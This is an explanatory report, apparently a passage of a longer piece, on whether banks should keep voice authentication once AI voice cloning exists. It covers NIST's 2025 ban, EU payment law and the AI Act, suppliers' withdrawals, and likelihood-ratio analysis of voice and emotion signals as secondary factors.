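The protection methods in their experiment used full details of the cloning program, an advantage for the defenders because a person who posts a video cannot know which program a criminal will use. Fan and colleagues also let the protection adapt to their clean-up method, with full access to its workings, but effective protection was still difficult to produce. They warn that protection tools may give people a false sense of security.

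The criminal also has more time, because the protection on a recording cannot be updated once it is online, while anyone who has saved a copy can try again with each new clean-up tool. Protective noise may still stop a casual attacker, but a bank cannot rely on it because most customers will not use it.

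## What do standards, regulators and suppliers now permit?

US federal agencies that follow the government's identity guidelines can no longer accept a voice as proof of identity, but private banks in the United States and Europe still can. NIST prohibits the method in the July 2025 edition of the guidelines: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used."

NIST gives no separate reason for the sentence, which appears among the rules on presentation attacks. Those rules require a spoofing detector for face recognition and recommend one for fingerprints and irises, but an agency cannot make voice acceptable by adding one. In comments on draft guidelines, the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had asked NIST to go further. It warned that AI was making face and voice biometrics easier to spoof, and wanted agencies to move away from remote biometric checks altogether,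 towards matching on the person's own device and help from live staff.

### What changed between the two NIST editions

The previous edition dates from 2017 and remained in force until 1 August 2025. NIST did not single out voice in it.

| Rule for biometrics | 2017 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | No specific ban | Prohibited |
| Physical authenticator as well | Required | Required |
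| False match rate (FMR) | 1 in 1,000 or better | 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | No figure | Should be below 5% |
| Spoofing detector | Recommended | Required for faces, recommended for fingerprints and irises |
| Spoofing attempts accepted in tests | Should be 10% or fewer | Should be below 7% |
| Failures in a row before a delay | 5, or 10 with a spoofing detector | 5, or 10 with a spoofing detector |
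| Failures in a row before biometrics are switched off | No fixed number | 50, or 100 with a spoofing detector |
| Non-biometric alternative | Not always required | Always required |

A physical authenticator is something the customer has, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret cryptographic key. A PIN or a date of birth doesn't qualify, so combining either with a voice already failed the 2017 rules. Most checks over an ordinary phone line failed too. The 2017 edition allowed voices to be compared at a central computer only if they came from specific devices that the system had identified by cryptography, and a caller who can ring from any handset doesn't meet that condition. The 2025 ban therefore changed less for telephone services than it seems to. It mainly closed the remaining route, a voice check inside an app on a registered device.

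Voice recognition would also have had difficulty meeting the new accuracy requirements. The Johns Hopkins–MIT team's best entry in NIST's 2024 evaluation had an equal error rate of 3.6 per cent. Cutting its FMR from that level to 0.01 per cent, a 360-fold reduction, would almost certainly push its FNMR above 5 per cent. NIST also requires one fixed threshold for everybody, so an agency could not relax it for a group whose voices the system recognises poorly.

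The retry limits are generous by comparison. At an FMR of one in 10,000, and if attempts were independent, a stranger who used all 50 would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent

That rate is tolerable for strangers, but it doesn't measure how often a system accepts clones. When Hong and colleagues set their verifier to this FMR, it accepted between 43 and 83 per cent of cloned recordings.

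An agency that stops using voice authentication cannot simply go back to security questions such as a mother's maiden name, because NIST forbids agencies to prompt people for them when they choose a password. NIST still permits one-time codes sent by text message or phone call, but as a "restricted" method. The agency must explain the risks to users, offer an unrestricted alternative and plan for when the codes are no longer acceptable. NIST also recommends checking for signs of a recent SIM change before sending a code, because a criminal who takes over the number will receive it.

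### Whom the guideline binds

NIST writes minimum requirements for federal information systems, apart from national security systems. Companies may follow them voluntarily, so a private American bank can keep its voice check without breaking a NIST rule. The guideline has no legal force in other countries.

The new NIST edition still has influence outside government, because suppliers want certificates that their products comply. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body that certifies identity services, has published criteria for the edition. A company that sells to federal agencies is unlikely to build a separate product with voice matching for customers who could use the certified one.

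American bank supervisors have been less strict. In 2021 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates them, advised banks to use multi-factor authentication or equally strong controls for high-risk customers and transactions. Its guidance covers call centres but does not ban voice. In an October 2024 letter on AI and cybersecurity, New York's Department of Financial Services went further and told the firms it supervises to consider avoiding authentication by text message, voice or video, and to prefer methods that deepfakes cannot impersonate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys. The letter explains how to meet existing rules and creates no new ones. A New York bank that keeps voice therefore does not automatically break the law, though after a fraud it would have to explain why it had ignored the advice.

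The Monetary Authority of Singapore published an information paper on deepfakes in 2025 that covers attacks on biometric authentication. It likewise leaves banks to decide which controls suit their risks. The United Kingdom kept the European system of two authentication elements when it left the EU, so it does not exclude voice either.

### European payment law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally requires a bank to ask for two independent elements when a customer accesses an account online or makes an electronic payment. This is called strong customer authentication, and its elements are drawn from three categories: knowledge, possession and inherence (something the customer is).

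In June 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which advises national supervisors on how to apply these rules, listed voice recognition among the acceptable inherence elements, along with fingerprints, faces and typing rhythm. To be accepted, a voice system must meet the technical standards, which require a "very low probability" that an unauthorised person passes as the payer but give no number. A bank could argue that an FMR of one in 10,000 is low enough, while a supervisor could disagree because of how often voice clones bypass such systems.

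The EBA also said in 2018 that the two elements must be of different kinds, and in 2019 that a user name or email address does not count as knowledge. A voice and an account number would therefore fail, but a voice and a secret PIN could pass in Europe. That second combination would have failed NIST's rules even before the ban.

According to the directive's preamble, payment orders given by telephone do not need the same protection as payments made through electronic platforms. A bank may therefore be able to take a payment order from a caller without requiring two authentication elements, which makes the quality of its own voice check more important.

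A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, published the compromise texts in April 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Council formally adopted the regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to voting results cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December and that the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, which the Irish law firm Arthur Cox says will be 20 days after publication. If it were published in January 2027, banks would have until late 2028.

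The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the final text preserves the core requirement for multi-factor authentication. According to Binar, a bank will be able to take both elements from the inherence category. That could make voice more attractive, because a bank could combine it with, say, the way a customer types or holds a phone, and ask for neither a PIN nor a device. Banks would be wise to confirm this in the published regulation before designing around it. The two elements would still have to be independent, because two biometric signals protect an account only if an attacker cannot fake both at once.

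### Who pays when a clone succeeds

European law makes banks bear some of the cost of weak voice checks. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to pass the check and move money, the customer has not authorised the payment. The bank must refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud.

The new regulation extends refunds to some frauds in which the customer personally makes the payment. It covers consumers manipulated by a criminal who poses as their own bank, using a channel that appears to be the bank's, such as a faked phone number. This applies whether the voice on the phone is real or synthetic. According to the Portugal Brief, the customer must notify the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to justify a refusal in writing. It can refuse only if it has objective grounds for suspecting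 fraud or gross negligence.

A parent who sends money after hearing a clone of a child's voice gets no such refund, because the caller did not pose as the bank. The rule would not have helped Fideuram or Arup either, because they are companies, not consumers. British consumers have wider protection, since banks there have had to reimburse most victims of authorised transfer fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim, whoever the fraudster pretended to be.

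The EU text also limits what a fraudster can do after a cloned voice passes authentication. Customers will be able to set a maximum for each payment or period. If someone raises the limit by phone or through an app, the higher limit takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. The customer can shorten the delay, but that change is also delayed. A fraudster who gets through with a cloned voice therefore cannot raise the limit and empty the account immediately. Phone companies will also have to take measures against faked caller numbers, which fraudsters use to deceive both customers and bank staff.

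### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats voice matching and emotion recognition differently. It classes many biometric systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. But it exempts biometric verification whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A bank's system that compares a caller's voice with one voiceprint for this purpose is therefore exempt.

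The Act's high-risk list does include remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by searching a database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. A bank that silently compares every caller's voice with those of known fraudsters could be covered, even if it uses the same network for its exempt one-to-one check.

The EU AI Act classifies any emotion recognition it permits as high-risk. It defines emotion recognition as software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned such software in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from tracking the emotions of its staff, but not those of its customers. A call contains both voices, so a bank that analyses customers for signs of distress has to make sure the software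 does not also score the agent.

The definition of emotion recognition does not cover software that detects whispering or a raised voice unless it also infers a feeling. It also excludes inferring emotion from written text, because text alone is not biometric data. Fear can be easier to detect in a transcript than in the sound, and a bank could analyse the transcript without triggering these rules, though data protection law would still apply.

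Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it, except when using some systems that the law permits for detecting crime. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Consent and stored voiceprints

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts biometric data used to identify a person in a special category. An organisation needs a specific legal ground to process it, which for a bank is usually the customer's explicit consent. Customers must be able to refuse or withdraw consent, so in practice the bank has to offer another way to authenticate. NIST also requires an alternative, but for security and usability reasons.

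The British tax authority, HMRC, enrolled about seven million callers in a voice service without making clear that they could decline. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner ordered it to delete the voiceprints of everyone who had not given explicit consent, about five million people. The regulator objected to how HMRC had collected the voices and did not find that the system was insecure.

The best-known American law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, explicitly covers voiceprints. A company must tell people in writing what it collects and why, obtain a written release, and destroy the data once the purpose is fulfilled or three years after the person's last contact, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Courts had allowed a claim for every scan, but a 2024 amendment limits each person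 to one award for repeated collection by the same method.

The Illinois law exempts most banks because they are subject to federal financial privacy rules. Their technology suppliers may not be exempt. Callers to the insurer John Hancock, for example, sued Amazon and Pindrop over voiceprints. The risk of such claims gives suppliers a reason unrelated to cloning to leave the business.

### OpenAI's advice and the banks' response

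In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. The company withheld the model from general release and recommended phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the point in July 2025 at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. He said it terrified him that some financial institutions, which he did not name, still accepted a voiceprint to move large sums, and called this "a crazy thing to still be doing". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, replied that the central bank might consider working with the industry on the problem, but she did not commit it to a rule.

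Altman's warning about voice is well supported, since clones had passed real bank checks by then. He went too far when he added that AI had defeated most ways of authenticating people other than passwords. A cloned voice can't defeat a security key, and criminals often steal passwords. He also had interests on both sides, since OpenAI develops speech synthesis and he co-founded World, a project that offers proof of identity based on iris scans.

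Lloyds, Santander and Halifax defended their voice checks after journalists passed them with cloned voices. HSBC and Fidelity still promote their voice services, and Services Australia still explains how to create a voiceprint. Wells Fargo pairs voice with another method, which is closer to what NIST and the New York regulator intended, although neither would choose voice as one of the two methods.

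This reluctance is partly practical. If an organisation with millions of enrolled callers, such as Centrelink, switches off voice authentication, those callers need another way to prove their identity the same day. Many will have forgotten their PIN or never had one, so some will go back to answering security questions.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon left the market

For some banks, the supplier decided what was permitted. Microsoft made speaker recognition generally available on its Azure cloud in November 2021 (Adeogba, 2021, *Announcing General Availability of Speaker Recognition*), but from the start it restricted who could use it. Customers had to register, work directly with a Microsoft account team, and keep to the use they had selected on the registration form (Microsoft, *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*).

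Microsoft later stopped taking new registrations for the Azure service and set 30 September 2025 as its end date, according to Picovoice, a competitor advertising its own product as a replacement. Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, gave a developer the same date. Closing the service did not in itself switch off bank systems built on Gatekeeper, a separate product from Nuance, which Microsoft bought in 2022.

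Amazon announced in May 2025 that it would end support for Amazon Connect Voice ID, its service for call centres, on 20 May 2026. The University of Waterloo researchers had reported successful attacks on the service two years before the announcement.

Those attacks, and the vulnerability of Azure's service in Jiang and colleagues' test, suggest that security concerns may have led to the withdrawals, but neither company cited voice cloning in its notice. The final text of NIST's ban did not prompt the withdrawals, because both companies had announced them before it was published in July 2025, though they could have seen earlier drafts. Amazon also let existing customers continue for a year. This is only weak evidence that it did not consider the product dangerous, because cloud suppliers usually give long notice to avoid locking out their customers' callers.

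The commercial explanation fits the facts at least as well. Microsoft had limited its service to a small group of approved customers, so it may never have earned much. For both companies, voice recognition was a minor product in a very large range, and it carried privacy duties and possible lawsuits that are less common for services such as transcription. Cloning would have added to the cost, because a supplier now has to maintain a spoofing detector and retrain it for each new generation of synthesisers. That makes the commercial explanation hard to separate from the security one.

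Specialists such as Pindrop have stayed in the market. They can sell clone detection as well as voice matching, so the spread of cloned voices increases demand for their products even though it also causes them problems. The withdrawal of two general cloud companies and the specialists' continued sales are therefore equally weak evidence about whether voice matching still works.

A bank that loses its supplier cannot transfer its voiceprints to another, because each network encodes voices differently and a voiceprint from Amazon's system won't work in a competitor's. If the bank has kept the enrolment recordings, and its customers' consent covers the new use, the new supplier can create new voiceprints from the recordings. Otherwise every customer has to enrol again, and the bank has to check their identity by some other means before it accepts the new voiceprint.

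## When is a voice or emotion signal acceptable as a secondary factor?

A bank can reasonably use voice as a secondary factor if a cloned voice alone would not let anyone move money or change the account's security settings. Emotion is too unreliable to use even as a secondary factor, though signs of distress can give an agent a reason to ask more questions.

### What a voice match is worth

A likelihood ratio shows how much a voice result should change the bank's view of a caller. For a match, it is the probability that a genuine caller passes divided by the probability that an attacker passes. Suppose genuine callers pass 97 per cent of the time, and ordinary impostors pass 0.01 per cent of the time. The ratio is

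0.97 / 0.0001 = 9,700

so a match favours the genuine caller by 9,700 to 1. In the test by Hong and colleagues, a verifier set to the same false match rate (FMR) accepted 56.2 per cent of clones from the program GPT-SoVITS. Against those clones, the ratio is only

0.97 / 0.562 ≈ 1.7

If one attacker in ten uses a voice clone, attackers pass about 5.63 per cent of the time on average (0.1 × 0.562 + 0.9 × 0.0001), and a genuine caller is about 17 times as likely to match as an attacker.

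A mismatch is evidence of a clone. Genuine callers fail 3 per cent of the time and clones fail 43.8 per cent of the time, so a clone is 0.438 / 0.03 = 14.6 times as likely as a genuine caller to produce a mismatch.

| Attackers who use a clone | A match favours the genuine caller by | A mismatch favours the attacker by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,700 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
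| 1 in 100 | 170 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 17 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| All | 1.7 to 1 | 14.6 to 1 |

Even a few AI voice clones remove most of a voice match's value as evidence of identity, but they hardly affect the value of a mismatch as a warning sign. Once clones are common, a voice check is therefore more useful for flagging suspicious attempts than for granting access.

A voice mismatch doesn't prove that a caller is an attacker. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls, 100 of them from attackers, and ten of those attackers use voice clones. The voice check stops about 94 attackers and passes about six, nearly all of them using clones. It also rejects about 3,000 genuine customers, so only one rejected caller in 33 is an attacker. The bank should therefore respond to a mismatch by asking for other proof of identity.

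The 97 per cent pass rate for genuine callers is an assumption, and it is probably too high for telephone calls at such a strict threshold. If only 85 per cent passed, a mismatch would point to a clone attacker over a genuine caller by only 2.9 to 1. A bank therefore has to measure how often its own customers fail before it treats a failure as strong evidence of an attack.

### Factors that fail together

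If two checks fail independently, the bank can multiply their likelihood ratios. NIST's *Studies of Biometric Fusion* found that this was one of the two most effective ways to combine biometric scores. Adding a face to one fingerprint cut false rejections by 64 to 85 per cent at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The checks may not fail independently when an attacker copies a customer's voice, because an attacker searching for a recording may also find the answer to the other check.

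Suppose criminals can find the date of birth of half a bank's customers and clone the voices of half. If the two were unrelated, a quarter of customers would be exposed in both ways. But people who post videos of themselves may also post birthday greetings. If the same half were exposed in both ways, asking for a date of birth would add no protection against a criminal with a voice clone.

Jim Mortensen of the research firm Datos Insights lists "voice plus PIN, or voice plus a security question" among the combinations banks are working on, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. The PIN is the better choice because a customer's relatives and social media followers may know the answer to a security question, such as the name of a first pet, but have no reason to know a random PIN.

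A cryptographic key on the customer's phone is more independent still. The bank sends the phone a fresh random number, the phone signs it with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. A recording of the customer doesn't help an attacker produce that signature. Jeremy Grant, who coordinates the industry group Better Identity Coalition, says in Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services* that deepfakes can imitate a voice or an ID card but cannot yet spoof public-key cryptography.

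Even combining voice with a device key does not prevent fraud when a criminal manipulates the customer into paying. The voice, phone and PIN are all genuine and the customer wants to pay, so more proof of identity does not help. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026), given to a US Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association, describes customers whom criminals have coached to lie about a payment and to distrust bank staff.

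### Requiring both or accepting either

A bank with two checks can require callers to pass both or accept either. In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, Daugman calculates how each rule affects the error rates when the checks are independent. If a caller must pass both, the combined false acceptance rate is the product of the two individual rates, but more genuine callers are rejected because either check can fail them. If one pass is enough, the combined false rejection rate is the product of the two individual rates, but more impostors are accepted because they only need to fool one check.

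Daugman's example combines a test that is wrong once in 100 attempts with one that is wrong once in 1,000. In 100,000 impostor attempts and 100,000 genuine ones, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors. Combining the tests produces 1,100 errors, whether a person must pass both or only one. Daugman concludes that a strong biometric is better alone than with a weaker one, if each operates at its equal error rate. But he counts a rejected customer and an accepted impostor as equally bad, which a bank normally does not. Requiring both tests cuts accepted impostors in his example from 100 to one.

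The next table applies the two rules to a voice check and a device key. The voice figures come from the earlier example. The device key figures are assumptions: one attacker in 1,000 controls the customer's phone, and 1 per cent of genuine callers cannot use theirs.

| Rule | Ordinary impostors accepted | Clone attackers accepted | Genuine callers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
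| Device key and voice | 0.00001% | 0.06% | 4% |
| Device key or voice | 0.11% | 56% | 0.03% |

When the bank requires a voice check as well as the device key, the check stops nearly every phone thief who doesn't have a voice clone, but only 44 per cent of those who do. It also quadruples the number of genuine callers the bank turns away. When the bank accepts either factor, the device key gives no protection against a clone, because the attacker can choose the voice check.

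Banks can end up with the "either" rule without intending to. This happens when a menu offers "use your voice instead" to callers who don't have their phone, or when an agent waives the device check because the voice matched.

### Resetting passwords and registering phones

Account recovery is the most dangerous place for an "either" rule. Suppose a bank requires a voice and a device key for every login, but lets a customer who has lost a phone register a new one by voice. An attacker with a voice clone has a 56 per cent chance of registering their own phone, which then passes every device check. With the figures above, the recovery route is 1,000 times easier for the attacker than the normal login, so it determines how secure the account is.

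The same applies to a forgotten password, and to a changed phone number if the bank sends codes to that number. The NIST guidelines treat changing a phone number as registering a new authenticator. An earlier edition, in *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, explains that registration is more sensitive than an ordinary login because an undetected attacker may gain lasting access.

Criminals already exploit this route without voice clones. The FFIEC, the council of US bank supervisors, warns in *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* that they frequently deceive call centre and help desk staff into resetting passwords and other credentials. A familiar voice would make such a request more persuasive.

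NIST sets out a safer procedure for federal agencies. Before adding an authenticator, the customer must log in at the account's existing security level, or at the new authenticator's level if that is lower. The agency must then notify the customer through a channel independent of the transaction. For a new phone number, that means a message to the old number or to an email address, because an attacker who made the change would receive any message sent to the new number.

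If a customer has lost every authenticator, NIST allows account recovery with a code saved earlier, a code sent to an address already on file, help from a trusted contact, or a repeat of the original identity check. Because customers seldom need recovery, NIST accepts that it may involve long waits. A bank could use the wait to contact the real customer.

Biometric Update's *Account takeovers via financial institution impersonation prompts FBI warning* quotes Jim Routh, an executive at the security company Saviynt, who recommends manual identity verification by phone call or text message for recovery. A phone call helps if the bank rings a number it has held for some time, but much less if an agent takes an incoming call and decides that the caller sounds right.

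A bank can accept weaker proof of identity for requests that protect an account. NIST requires only one factor to report a lost or stolen authenticator, because failing to cancel a stolen device usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. NIST does not accept voice for this, but its reasoning suggests that a private bank could freeze an account based on a matching voice. A criminal with a voice clone could then inconvenience the customer but not take money. Unfreezing the account should require the stronger checks.

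### Which roles suit a voice check?

| Role | What the voice result can do | Acceptable? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole key | Give full access to the account | No | A spoofing detector and a limit on retries reduce the risk but do not add a second factor |
| Second factor beside a device key | Complete a login that also needs the device | Yes, for routine business | The bank always requires both, offers an alternative to voice, and never uses voice to replace the device |
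| Passive risk score | Add checks | Yes | A good score never removes a check, and the bank measures errors on its own calls |
| Known-fraudster watchlist | Prompt an agent to look more closely | Yes, with legal advice | The list is short and contains confirmed cases, and a person reviews every alert |
| Low-risk enquiries | Release information that is of little use to a thief | Yes | The caller cannot hear balances or payments or change any details |

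These judgements apply to private banks, not to US federal agencies bound by NIST's ban.

Voice works best as a passive risk score. Software scores the caller's voice in the background and combines the result with other signals, such as an unfamiliar phone or a recently changed address. Stearns Bank in the United States told American Banker that it uses biometrics at login together with multi-factor authentication and signals such as device changes. The voice score remains useful only if it can add checks but not remove them. If a good score lets callers skip the PIN, the bank has returned to the "either" rule, under which a voice match alone is enough.

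A watchlist catches repeat offenders who use their own voices but misses fraudsters who use a clone of the customer's voice. It complements the other checks but will become less useful if cloning spreads.

Limiting voice checks to low-risk enquiries is the hardest condition to meet, because even a list of recent payments can help a criminal deceive the customer later. A bank might safely tell a caller who has passed only a voice check whether a replacement card is in the post, but not where it has sent the card.

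*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* is stricter about all these roles. Mattukat and Lichter argue that organisations should generally use biometrics only on the customer's own device, because sending and storing biometric data centrally raises security and privacy problems. Their 14 patterns include fingerprints, faces and irises but not voices. A voice check on the phone itself would keep the voiceprint out of a central database but would not stop a clone played to the phone.

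### Emotion as a prompt for human review

Emotion is weaker evidence than voice, and even the best software mislabels the emotion in about half of natural clips. The most plausible use of an emotion signal is to help an agent notice a customer acting under a criminal's influence. Goldstein and Sattar suggest that changes in speaking intensity or in the pattern of a customer's responses may reveal that someone is coaching them during the call. They describe this as work in progress and give no accuracy figures.

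Even under optimistic assumptions, most flags would be false alarms. Suppose software flags 80 per cent of coached customers and only 10 per cent of others, and one call in 750 involves coaching. The one-in-750 figure is Goldstein and Sattar's for all flagged calls, so the true share of coached calls is probably lower. In 75,000 calls, the software would flag 80 of the 100 coached customers and 7,490 others, so about one flag in 95 would be correct. If an agent spent five minutes on each false alarm, the false alarms would take about 620 hours of staff time, and thousands of upset customers would face extra questions.

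The bank would do better to use the software only on payments that already look unusual. If one in 50 payments to new recipients were fraudulent, 1,000 calls about such payments would include 20 frauds. The software would flag 16 of them and 98 genuine payments, so about one flag in seven would be correct. It would also miss four frauds, so the bank must never skip the normal questions because a customer sounds calm.

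An alert should lead only to a conversation with a trained person. The agent can slow the call down, ask whether someone else is listening or giving instructions, and offer to ring back. The bank should not refuse a payment or record a suspicion of fraud because of an emotion label. Benda lists signs that staff can check more directly, including extreme urgency, demands for secrecy and payments to a "safe account".

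### Stronger checks for payments

Sending someone's savings abroad requires stronger authentication than checking an order. The FFIEC advises banks to strengthen authentication as the risk of a transaction rises, taking into account the amount, the sensitivity of the information and whether the bank can reverse the payment. Four checks are particularly useful after a voice match because they don't depend on how the caller sounds.

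With app confirmation, the bank's app shows the recipient and the amount, and the customer approves the payment there. An "approve" button alone is risky because attackers can send requests until a tired customer presses it. NIST therefore requires the customer to carry a secret from one channel to the other. On a phone call, the agent could read out a six-digit code for the customer to type into the app. NIST still does not consider this method resistant to phishing, because a criminal can call the bank and the customer at the same time, pretend to the customer to be the bank, and pass the code along. The customer's best protection is to read the payment details on the screen before typing the code.

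In a call-back, the agent ends the call and rings a number that the bank stored before the request. The number on the agent's display is no substitute, because a fraudster can fake it. Fraudsters fake banks' numbers in the same way, and Benda cites two large banks that found that 40 per cent of calls apparently from their own numbers were spoofed. A call-back fails if the criminal has recently changed the stored number, taken over the customer's SIM or stolen the phone, so the bank should check for recent changes first.

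A company can require two people to approve a large payment, and the bank can refuse to release it until both have confirmed. The second person has to verify the request independently, because relying on a colleague's word adds no protection, as the €95 million fraud at Fideuram showed (McConvey, 2026, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*). A private customer might nominate a relative as the second approver, but some relatives commit financial abuse, so the choice has to remain with the customer.

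Delaying an unusual payment for a few hours gives the customer time to see a notification and object. It can also help a customer who was tricked into requesting the payment, since a criminal's story often depends on urgency. A delay is less effective if the criminal has warned the victim to expect one, and it can be costly for someone completing a house purchase. A bank could delay only payments that are large or go to new recipients, and let customers arrange expected payments in advance.

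App confirmation and call-backs mainly stop impostors. When a criminal has coached the real customer, these checks only reach someone who is already persuaded. A delay and a conversation with an independent second person are more likely to interrupt that kind of fraud.

### Are security questions any better?

The strongest argument for keeping voice is that the usual alternative for telephone customers, answering personal questions, is poor. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, studied the personal questions that Google used to help people back into their accounts. They found the answers far less secure than user-chosen passwords, and even easier to guess than facts such as the distribution of surnames would suggest. This was partly because many people had given false answers, which protect an account only if they are harder to guess than the true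 ones.

An attacker had a 19.7 per cent chance of guessing English-speaking users' answer to one question at the first attempt, according to PLANADVISER's *Secret Questions Can Be Easy to Break*. Even if every genuine customer remembered the answer, a correct reply would favour the customer by only

1 / 0.197 ≈ 5.1

to 1. A voice match does better than that if no more than about one attacker in three uses a clone.

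Customers sometimes forget the answers to their own security questions. Google (2015) reported on its security blog that American English speakers could recall their father's middle name 76 per cent of the time and their first phone number 55 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, only 42 per cent would get both right. A thief who has bought the answers and always gives them correctly is 1 / 0.76 ≈ 1.3 times as likely as the real customer to get the middle name right, so a right answer is slight evidence that the caller is the thief.

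The Google figures are more than ten years old and concern online accounts. A bank can instead ask about recent transactions, which are harder to buy in bulk, although a criminal who has passed a voice check once may know those too. Still, the figures make it plausible that voice is more secure than knowledge-based checks, as Lloyds claims. Vice got into a Lloyds account with a voice clone, but still thought most consumers were probably better off with voice while clone fraud remained rare. It made an exception for public figures with many good recordings online.

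Security questions also hurt genuine customers. An older customer in New Zealand failed her bank's telephone questions in August 2025 and lost access to online banking. She said it made her feel like a scammer, according to the Banking Ombudsman's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026). The ombudsman did not find the bank at fault. A voice check might have spared her the questions, but only if she had enrolled beforehand.

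### Callers without smartphones or with disabilities

A voice check needs no app, screen or keypad, and the caller has nothing to remember. That can matter to customers who are blind, have shaky hands or have a poor memory. It also suits people who own only a landline. If a bank removed voice and required an app, some of these customers would lose independent access to their money and might have to share their details with a helper.

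Voice checks exclude people who cannot speak, and they may work poorly for people whose speech is impaired or varies from day to day. They may also reject customers with strong accents more often. A bank that keeps voice checks for accessibility therefore also has to offer an accessible alternative, and should compare rejection rates for disabled customers with those for other customers.

Customers without a smartphone can also use alternatives to voice, such as a small code generator, perhaps one that reads the digits aloud, or a printed card of single-use codes. NIST requires codes of at least six digits, so a stranger's guess has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching a random code. However, the customer can lose the card, and a carer or burglar can copy it. For a landline customer, combining the card with a voice check would be reasonable protection, since an attacker would need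 both the codes and a clone of the customer's voice.

### A ban or layered use?

Many in the banking industry prefer combining voice with other defences to banning it. Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance* reports that the US financial sector's 2026 guidance on AI attacks, to which more than 130 experts contributed, advises firms to combine several defences because no single one is sufficient. Benda likewise calls for "multiple independent signals". TechRadar's opinion article *AI voice fraud is exploiting contact centers* describes voice within a layered system as one of the most powerful anchors of digital identity, offering fraud intelligence that passwords and PINs cannot.

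The test results seem to contradict that last claim. An attacker guessing a random four-digit PIN has a 0.03 per cent chance of success within three tries, while a single GPT-SoVITS clone had a 56 per cent chance of fooling Hong and colleagues' verifier. Spoofing detectors reduce this risk, but they miss many clones made by unfamiliar programs. A customer can also reveal a PIN to a convincing caller, so the two checks are most useful together.

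NIST's outright ban on voice authentication is easier to defend because its guidelines never allow a biometric without a physical authenticator. An agency that already has a device key gains more by adding a PIN or a fingerprint than by adding voice. The ban also prevents staff in layered systems from gradually starting to treat a voice match as sufficient. A risk score that can only add checks arguably falls outside the ban's purpose, since it does not authenticate anyone.

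Whether a private bank should drop voice as a factor depends largely on what would replace it. The bank loses little if customers move to device keys, code generators or printed codes. If they return to security questions such as their mother's maiden name, dropping voice prevents the rare attacker with a voice clone from exploiting the voice check, but makes fraud easier for the many who have bought the answers.
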